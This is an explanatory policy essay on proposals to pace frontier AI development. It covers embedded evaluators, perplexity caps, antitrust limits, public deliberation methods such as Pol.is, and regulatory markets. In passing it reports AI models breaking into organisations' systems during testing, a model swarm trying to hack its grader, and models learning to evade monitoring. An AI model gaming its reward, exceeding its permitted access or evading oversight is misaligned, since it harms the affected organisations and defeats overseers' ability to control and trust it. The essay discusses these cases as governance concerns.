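Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the model-testing organisation METR, ongoing access similar to its employees'. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei wants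 governments to require it of the other companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things for evaluators to monitor: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company allocates its computing power.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Only the first step requires no one else's consent. It doesn't slow development by itself, but with it in place, companies could check one another's promises in the second step.

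In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they want it to be possible to slow down later. They do not ask for a pause, a law or a limit on any model. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement* later put the number of signatories above 1,300.

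The request is so modest that a person could sign it and still oppose slowing down, so the signatures are better evidence of how insiders see the race than of support for a slowdown. The signatories say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge would help in a stag hunt, where each side holds back only if it expects the other to.

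### Three ways to stop a model

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results, such as California's SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important ones. By June 2026 he thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, had resolved that uncertainty. He proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can fly.

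Two other proposals followed that autumn. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who can stop a model |
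|---|---|---|
| Aviation-style testing (Amodei) | Release of models above a compute threshold | Government, using tests by a qualified third party |
| Agreed limits (Altman and Brockman) | How far capabilities may advance before safeguards are adequate | The companies themselves |
| Statutory ban (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits | Government, by enforcing the statute |

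Under Amodei's June proposal, the tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model only because of these risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Government inspectors or licensed private evaluators could do the testing. But blocking a model's release would not prevent harm it had already done inside the company. Claude's break-ins happened during testing, and automated research happens inside the company even if it never releases the model. The embedded evaluators that Amodei added in September fill part of this gap, because they would see a model during training.

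Agreed limits would apply before release, and companies could adopt them without waiting for Congress, but enforcing them would be difficult. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". That suggests a company can stop for a while on its own. But they named no outside verifier or government overseer, so rivals would have to trust such claims.

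The Sanders–Casar bill goes furthest. Besides the ban, it would pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Elected representatives would have made the decision, and enforcement would not depend on the companies' goodwill. But a statute must define the systems it forbids, and Congress is slow to correct a bad definition. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

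### Perplexity as a yardstick

All three proposals need a way to tell when a model has reached the line. A compute threshold like the one in the AI Act becomes less reliable over time. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

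A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token. To measure how well it does this, researchers give it text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

loss = average of −ln(probability assigned to the actual token)

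perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives the actual token a probability of one quarter every time, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. VIPS's *Perplexity* explains that a model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity is about 2.

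Pachocki chose perplexity because he argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large amount of data, and that most surprising new abilities appear as prediction improves. The measure also works no matter how much of the research AI has automated. Ordinary tests detect only the abilities that someone thought to test for, and Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which abilities will come next. He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the current method of monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts.

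Published data support Amodei's claim that progress has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. However, the data come from one company and a small amount of test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement.

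Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most important limitation is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs to teach it skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The last column shows their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index.

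| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, yet o3 beats it by 12 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The same pattern appears over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, although they are almost three years apart.

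Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a cap would leave unaffected. At the same perplexity, open-weight reasoning models still improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best such models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If closed models behave similarly, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow it by less than that, because companies would move money and staff to the stages the cap doesn't cover.

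Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for high scores can learn to get them by cheating, and the swarm's attempt to hack its grader is behaviour of that kind.

His remaining objection is that companies can change the score by altering how they train a model or format the test. Companies usually want a good score, but near a cap they would want a bad one. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, expects a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most measures, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on known test text would be trivial. Each company currently tests its models on its own private code,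 so outsiders could not easily detect such sabotage.

Even honest scores are hard to compare, partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other uses 1,200 tokens, its loss per token is 0.75, so it seems far closer to the limit. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit per token would bind Anthropic first. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* solves this by multiplying each model's loss per token by its number of tokens to recover the total, then dividing by a common number, which gives 0.90 for both. The companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had used in training.

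Perplexity rewards justified confidence as well as correct answers. On ten yes-or-no questions, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time gets all ten right and has a loss of 0.51. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.01 on the tenth gets one wrong but has a lower loss, 0.47. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that, for a common type of language model, choosing the model with lower perplexity will not always select the more accurate one.

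These are strong reasons not to use perplexity alone, though Pachocki did not propose doing so. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, instead propose restricting the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently and companies can't evade by relabelling their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. Safety research could continue with the remaining computing power. This approach has an advantage over a cap on finished models, under which companies could keep accumulating better training methods and use them all at once when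 the cap ended.

Advocates of pacing have worked out when to stop development in far more detail than when to resume it. Measures of capability cannot show when it is safe to continue, and Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers will soon be able to get strong evidence of safety. A new monitoring tool might meet Pachocki's milestone and still miss a model that has learned to evade monitoring.

### Objections and replies

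The most common objection is that rivals abroad would continue. In the debate over *AI pause will likely backfire*, critics argued that a pause would push work to countries that had not joined it. One commenter replied that this assumes international arms control is impossible, and another answered that the leaders of several major powers regard AI as a strategic technology they must have. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic and international rules, though less so about domestic ones, and adds that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

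A leading country could still slow down somewhat by itself. Suppose it is 12 months ahead and cuts its speed to half that of its rival. The rival catches up after 24 months, during which the leader makes 12 months' worth of progress and gains 12 months for safety work. The gain is the same at any other reduced speed, so a country that slows down alone can gain at most as much time as its lead. If the lead is only a few months, Amodei's "year or two" requires agreement with rivals. It also requires good security, because a rival could end the lead at once by stealing the leader's methods.

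Critics also worry that pacing would entrench the leading companies. That depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one company scores 100 on a capability index and another scores 80. If each may gain at most 10 points a year, the leader can keep its 20-point lead. If no company may pass 110, the follower can catch up. Limits on the rate of progress, which Amodei proposes for companies in democratic countries, therefore protect leaders more than absolute limits do. Embedded evaluators and mandatory tests would burden small companies most, as audits do. Amodei's June proposal exempts models below a compute threshold, but suspicion is reasonable when the leading companies draft the rules.

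Delay would also postpone cures and other benefits. Amodei accepts this but argues that progress would still seem fast. He would also speed up regulation in other areas. He notes that drug approval typically takes seven to eight years in the United States or Europe, and suggests that regulators prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. If pacing delayed a drug's discovery by a year and reforms cut a year from its approval, patients would get it on the same date. But a government could adopt the slowdown without the reforms.

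Finally, antitrust law may prevent the companies from slowing down together. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly would reduce competition. A safety motive may not excuse it. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint slowdown on the grounds that competition makes models unsafe.

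AI companies have several ways to slow development without breaching antitrust law. Each company can adopt its own limit, although a court might infer an agreement if the companies made their restraint conditional on one another's. Congress can impose a common rule or grant an exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, but the government would have to show that pacing AI qualifies. The companies may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all, even where they could not lawfully agree on the same limit among themselves. The Supreme Court has protected such joint lobbying since 1961.

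## The case for public consent, and what participation costs

If AI companies lobby together for a law to slow themselves down, they still choose what to ask for. People who put legitimacy first object to this even when they like the law, because they think that who decides matters as much as the decision.

Within a week of Amodei's September essay, the media scholar Dave Karpf made this objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agrees that AI development should slow down and believes Amodei is sincere. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei could revise them if they hindered the company.

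Karpf mainly objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. He says bank supervisors are effective because a government sends them and can impose huge fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what employees at the next desk earn for similar work, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from the company's own funders. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

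The Enron comparison is good evidence that it matters who pays evaluators, but weaker evidence that governments need to compel evaluation. American law already required Enron to have an outside audit, and the audit failed anyway. Enron chose Andersen and paid it for consulting as well as auditing. Making outside evaluation compulsory would therefore not be enough if each company could still choose and pay its own evaluator.

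Amodei had asked governments to require embedded evaluators, and his follow-up essay proposed legislation on risk assessment, auditing and a speed limit, as Mowshowitz (2026) sets out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. It is therefore not quite fair to say that he wants the industry to regulate itself. Karpf's remaining objection is that a company should not draft the rules that bind it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he prefers to make companies liable when their products hack websites, and expects that they would then slow down on their own to avoid ruinous fines. This is an argument for public authority, which an elected government could exercise without consulting citizens about each model.

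An American law would still leave out most of the people American models affect. On 23 November 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, closed a summit in Barbados by asking member states to begin talks on a global framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford to apply it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants countries to develop it within a year.

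Guterres argued that power used to shift among countries but is now moving to "a small number of companies and persons". He believes the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and 111 of the countries that attended were new to international talks on AI.

But the UN represents governments, many of which do not hold free elections. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has as many votes in the General Assembly as India, with 1.4 billion. Agreement may also come late. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may be politically feasible only in a crisis.

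### Why ask the public?

Some people think that anyone exposed to a risk is owed the chance to consent to it, whatever the outcome. On this view, a company that chose the right level of risk for the world would still have wronged the people who bear it, because it never asked them. Guterres said in Barbados that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

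Consent can't require unanimous agreement, however, or one refusal among eight billion people would stop everything. A slowdown also imposes a risk, and patients waiting for a cure have not agreed to it. So people are probably owed a fair procedure in which they or their representatives have a say, and advocates of pacing owe them this as much as advocates of speed do.

Others value consent because rules without it tend to fail. Scharpf argues that legitimacy gives people a reason to comply. Guterres made a similar argument to the Security Council the day after the summit, saying that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Rules with narrow support are also easy to reverse. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of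 the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Unlike the argument from fairness, this one depends on the facts. Nuclear energy is a mixed example, since strict regulation did not stop Germany from closing its last reactors in 2023. If consent matters only because it makes rules last, a government could skip it whenever a rule would last without it.

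### Does participation have to be slow?

Taiwan held one of the quickest trials. In early 2024, scammers were using deepfakes of celebrities in online advertisements, and the government did not want to respond with censorship. The Ministry of Digital Affairs sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. It then chose a sample to match the population by gender, age and place of residence. The ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that 447 people met online on 23 March in 44 groups, 12 of which were made up of digital practitioners.

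The ministry used deliberative polling, a method that compares people's opinions before and after they read briefing materials and discuss the issue. Seven scholars and experts advised on the event and the materials. Software managed speaking time and prompted quiet participants to talk. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says AI only facilitated the discussion, and that people had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea went further.

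Participants disagreed about whether to rely on self-regulation by the large platforms or on stronger government oversight. A Japanese page, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, emphasises the changes in opinion. After the discussion, 85.5 per cent supported substantial fines for platforms that misuse AI in ways that harm the integrity of information, down 4.4 percentage points, and 85.3 per cent supported giving platforms the main responsibility, down 3.2 points. Discussion made people slightly more cautious, but a large majority had favoured both measures beforehand, so an ordinary survey would have found much the same thing.

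On 17 April the ministry discussed the results with large technology companies, which responded favourably to the idea of submitting their language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre. The ministry also connected the assembly to a draft anti-fraud law that would make platforms disclose deepfakes in advertisements. The legislature passed the law that July, but the cabinet had already proposed the draft, and the ministry wrote only that the assembly's results would "correspond" to it. Participedia, a database of public participation, records changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour but none in policy.

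The meeting with the companies still came only ten weeks after the experts' meeting in February. So participation can be fast when the question is well defined and a ministry is ready to use the answer.

Participation can also be cheap. The Collective Intelligence Project estimates that an in-person deliberative poll costs $1–2 million and a global assembly more than $10 million. Its *2024 Annual Report* describes the pilot of its Global Dialogues (unrelated to the UN's Global Dialogue) as 10 to 100 times cheaper. In the pilot, 1,200 people in 68 countries answered 40 questions in eight languages through the online platforms Prolific and Remesh. More than 75 per cent preferred international coordination to separate national approaches. A similar share said they would give up significant benefits, including health advances and financial support, to prevent any single actor from dominating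 AI.

That finding challenges advocates of speed, who assume that people want the benefits as soon as possible. But respondents lose nothing by giving up a benefit in a questionnaire, and people with a sick relative might answer differently. The organisation says it is presenting the findings to AI companies, policymakers and universities, but doesn't mention any decision that changed as a result.

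### How Pol.is finds agreement

Another worry about participation is that it lowers the quality of decisions, because loud minorities take over or a majority ignores everybody else. Pol.is, an online voting tool, tries to avoid both problems by looking for statements that opposed groups accept. It works in five steps:

1. The organisers write some starting statements. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on them and add statements of their own for others to vote on.
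2. The software arranges the votes in a grid, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement.
3. A statistical method called principal components analysis finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and places each person on a two-dimensional map. People who vote alike end up close together.
4. Another method, k-means clustering, divides the map into groups. It starts with a guess at the centre of each group, assigns every person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.
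5. For each statement, the software estimates the probability that a random member of each group agrees, and multiplies the results:

group-aware consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B) × …

Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300.

| | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Agreement overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 98% | 60% | 86.6% | 0.59 |
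| Statement 2 | 86% | 85% | 85.7% | 0.73 |

Statement 1 would win an ordinary vote, but Statement 2 scores higher on Pol.is because a group that dislikes a statement lowers its score even if the group is small.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used this method to train a language model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible responses. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults to write a public version. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

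Pol.is sorted the participants into two groups. The researchers added statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so statement 2 in the table would have been included but statement 1 would not. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Public input did not meaningfully lower the model's quality on the researchers' tests. The model trained on the public version scored 72.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and understanding, against 72.4 for the other model, and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, against 85.2. It also showed less bias in all nine categories tested.

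The public's model matched Americans' political opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less well across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People can evidently approve of how an AI behaves even if it doesn't share their views.

The effect on Anthropic's products was smaller than the project's organisers suggested. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) said that the version of Claude released that March "was based on the constitution we created", but Anthropic's documentation for that release mentions one added principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. It is also hard to know how closely any model follows its constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model follows a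 specific principle.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus softens this, but only for minorities whose votes are distinctive enough to form a group. If there are two groups and 5 per cent of each rejects a statement that everybody else accepts, the statement scores 0.90 and passes easily, even if those people are the only ones it harms. Adding groups also lowers the score, so a statement with 85 per cent support in every group scores 0.72 if there are two groups and 0.61 if there are three.

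A deeper limitation is that Pol.is finds what people already agree on. Nearly everyone can accept that AI should be both safe and useful. The trilemma is about what to do when such goals conflict, and *Collective Constitutional AI* left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. To learn how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk, organisers would have to ask them directly.

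In May 2023 OpenAI offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each to test other democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It received nearly 1,000 applications. The ten winning teams designed their own trials, so the programme had no single sample or method. That June, OpenAI also ran a pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project in which members of the US public ranked the risks of AI. Andresen (2023), in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, wrote that the ranking would inform OpenAI's tests and its criteria for releasing models. The organisers' record gives the ranking as the result and does not mention any release that the ranking changed.

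A later exercise had a clearer effect. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and revised some passages that respondents disagreed with. OpenAI still decided which of the public's suggestions to accept.

### When public trust keeps regulators honest

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical version of the argument that rules work better with public trust. It models AI governance as a game among three populations. Users either trust and adopt an AI system or stay away, developers comply with safety rules or break them, and regulators enforce the rules or shirk. The game is evolutionary, which means that players tend to copy more successful members of their own population, without having to work out the best strategy.

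In one set of numbers from the paper, a safe product is worth 4 to the user, a sale is worth 4 to the developer, and the regulator receives 4 in funding when users adopt. Compliance costs the developer 0.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, and punishing a violator costs it another 0.5 and the developer 1.5. Suppose also that an unsafe product costs the user 2. If users adopt, the payoffs are:

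| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Shirks | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Breaks rules | Enforces | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Breaks rules | Shirks | −2 | 4 | 4 |

If users stay away, they get nothing, and compliance and enforcement still cost 0.5 each.

In every case, the regulator does better by shirking. Developers then earn 4 by breaking the rules and 3.5 by complying, so they break them. Users keep losing 2, so they give up on AI. Heavier fines would not help, because nobody would impose them.

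A government could pay regulators for each violator they catch. Suppose this reward is worth 1.5 after the cost of punishment, and users always adopt the AI systems. Enforcement is then worthwhile for regulators only while more than a third of developers are breaking the rules. When fewer do, regulators start to shirk and violations rise again. Alalawi and colleagues found cycles of this kind in their simulations.

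The outcome improves if users can see each regulator's record and adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that shirks now loses its funding as well as its reputation. If all developers comply and a share *x* of users trusts on this condition while the rest stay away, then

gain from enforcing = 4*x* − 0.5

Regulators do better by enforcing than by shirking when *x* is above one eighth. Developers have a reason to comply when the share of users willing to adopt, multiplied by the share of regulators who enforce, is above one third. If everyone participates, the regulator's payoff is 3.5 for enforcing and zero for shirking, and the developer would lose more from punishment than it would save by breaking the rules.

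So regulators have reason to work for the public only if users are willing to be persuaded, rather than accepting or refusing everything.

This only works if enforcement is cheap enough. If it costs 5 instead of 0.5, even a regulator that every user trusts loses 1 by enforcing the rules. The paper treats this as a realistic danger for frontier AI, because testing it takes expensive computing power and scarce experts. It recommends that governments build their own capacity or subsidise organisations that can do the work.

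The model is less informative about people who do not use AI. In it, users influence regulators by refusing to adopt AI, an option that the organisations Claude broke into did not have. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants to give governments a similar power. She said at the summit that a country should be able to cut off its access to an AI model in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". That would help against a faulty product but not against an attack from abroad, and losing a customer as small as Barbados might matter little to a company.

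Real regulators also usually get their money from taxpayers or fees rather than directly from users' trust. A legislature would have to supply the missing incentive by replacing the head of an agency that shirks or cutting its budget. Users can judge a regulator only if they can see its work, and the accord's audits are unpublished. *Trust or Check?* (2026) extends this research to repeated dealings between users and developers, treating trust as a decision to check less often. It warns that under the wrong incentives companies can shift more and more risk onto their users.

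### Power, samples and secrecy

In all of these trials, the organisers were free to ignore the result. An advisory process can even make matters worse if it lets a company claim public support for something it was going to do anyway. The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that democracy involves more than public input.

But governments can connect the same methods to binding decisions. In 2017 an Irish assembly of randomly selected citizens, who had time to study the question, recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. Voters had the final say in a referendum the following year, and 66 per cent approved the change. An AI company could make a weaker commitment by promising to publish its reasons whenever it rejects a recommendation.

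The samples are also less representative than they look. In Taiwan, fewer than 1 per cent of the text messages produced a valid response. People who answer a government message about AI are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't, and matching the sample by age and gender does not correct for that. Global Dialogues averaged about 18 participants per country. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, so the results can't show what people in any one country think.

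Organisers could reduce these problems by paying people more, inviting them repeatedly and recruiting larger samples, although the trials would then lose some of their advantage in speed and cost. The fairest comparison is with the people who decide now, and a thousand Americans, though a poor sample of humanity, are a better one than the executives of a single company.

Some questions may be too technical for a public vote. Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project told OpenAI's forum that it makes no sense to ask people what evaluations they would design for a model. They can say which harms worry them most, and experts can then design the tests. Similarly, the public could set the highest risk it will accept in return for earlier cures, and experts could estimate whether a model exceeds it.

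This division works less well when the experts disagree. If the public sets a limit of 1 per cent and credible estimates range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, somebody has to decide whom to believe. The public could settle in advance who bears the burden of proof, for example by requiring a developer to show that the risk is below the limit before releasing a model. Juries already apply a burden of proof to expert evidence they could not have produced themselves.

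Secrecy is a harder problem, because an open assembly can't discuss how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or which weaknesses it has found in a bank's computers. A small panel of randomly chosen citizens could examine such evidence in private, but everyone else would then have to trust the panel. None of these trials tried this. They dealt with online fraud, chatbot behaviour and people's general hopes and fears about AI, and none asked the public whether a company should train or release a particular dangerous model.

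## Institutions designed to serve all three goals

Several proposals for governing frontier AI build on the idea that the public should set the acceptable level of risk and experts should test models against it. Their designers think speed, safety and public control conflict partly because governments give powers to the wrong bodies or use those powers at the wrong time. If a legislature sets the risk limit in advance, developers don't have to wait for a slow legislative decision before each release.

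The two tasks can't be fully separated, though. A vague standard leaves the experts to decide nearly everything, while a detailed one soon goes out of date. Someone also has to check that the experts apply the standard honestly, which is difficult when the companies they oversee are also their customers.

### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed the best-known design in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In the latest version, Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that AI regulation suffers from two deficits. Legislatures and agencies can't turn laws into technical requirements fast enough, so they leave the details to industry standards bodies. That creates a democratic deficit, because people whom nobody elected then make choices about values. A regulatory market would work as follows:

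1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI may approve fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low incidence of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private organisations apply for licences to act as regulators, and each must show that its methods achieve those outcomes.
3. The government requires AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. They can choose which one and can switch.
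4. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations. It may build AI tools for the job, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions.
5. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

Elected politicians would still choose the values, and a regulator could change a test without waiting for a new law. It could also hold licences in several countries, so each government would not have to pay to build the same expertise. An earlier draft, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), says that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than quality, because all of them would have to meet the government's targets.

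But this only works if the government can measure the outcomes. It can measure bank fraud because banks process millions of transactions, but severe AI accidents are much rarer. Suppose the government will tolerate a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe at each company, and a lax regulator allows 1 per cent. If that regulator oversees five companies for ten years, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of them has a catastrophe. In that case, its record looks as good as a strict rival's, and it attracts more customers because it asks for less.

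The government could instead count more frequent events, such as near misses or safeguards that fail in tests. It would then need enough expertise to know whether these events predict a catastrophe. The 2023 draft accepts that governments would have to develop this expertise and make the threat of losing a licence realistic. A regulatory market therefore reduces the need for skilled public officials but does not remove it.

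*Both eyes open* (2023) models a regulatory market as an evolutionary game and warns governments against paying regulators only for the violations they catch. As in the trust model of Alalawi and colleagues, regulators paid this way lose their incentive to monitor once most companies behave well. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found.

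The closest proposal in the U.S. Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan (2026) lists it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, to report on it at least every six months. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

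However, the bill leaves more than technical detail to the verifiers. It requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but does not say how many earlier cures would justify a given chance of disaster. Reasonable people disagree about that, and under Hadfield and Clark's design, the legislature was supposed to decide it.

### Certification in return for legal protection

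*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) draws on regulatory markets but makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, each with its own published standards for safety and security. A developer could ask one of these bodies for a certificate, and the body would then audit the developer once a year. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when a customer misuses its model. The developer would lose that protection if the body withdrew the certificate or if the developer acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

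Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to empty a pensioner's bank account. Today the pensioner could try to sue the developer for careless safeguards. If the developer had a certificate, the pensioner could normally sue only the fraudster. Ball points out that fraud victims can't sue the telephone company either, and argues that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would otherwise write the first real safety standards. But a model, unlike a telephone line, might teach an attacker a skill they lack, such as how to make a weapon.

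The protection does not cover harm that a developer causes by using its own models. The organisations that Claude broke into during testing, for example, could still sue. Developers would therefore keep a financial reason to prevent their models from escaping control, but would have much less reason to fear lawsuits over misuse.

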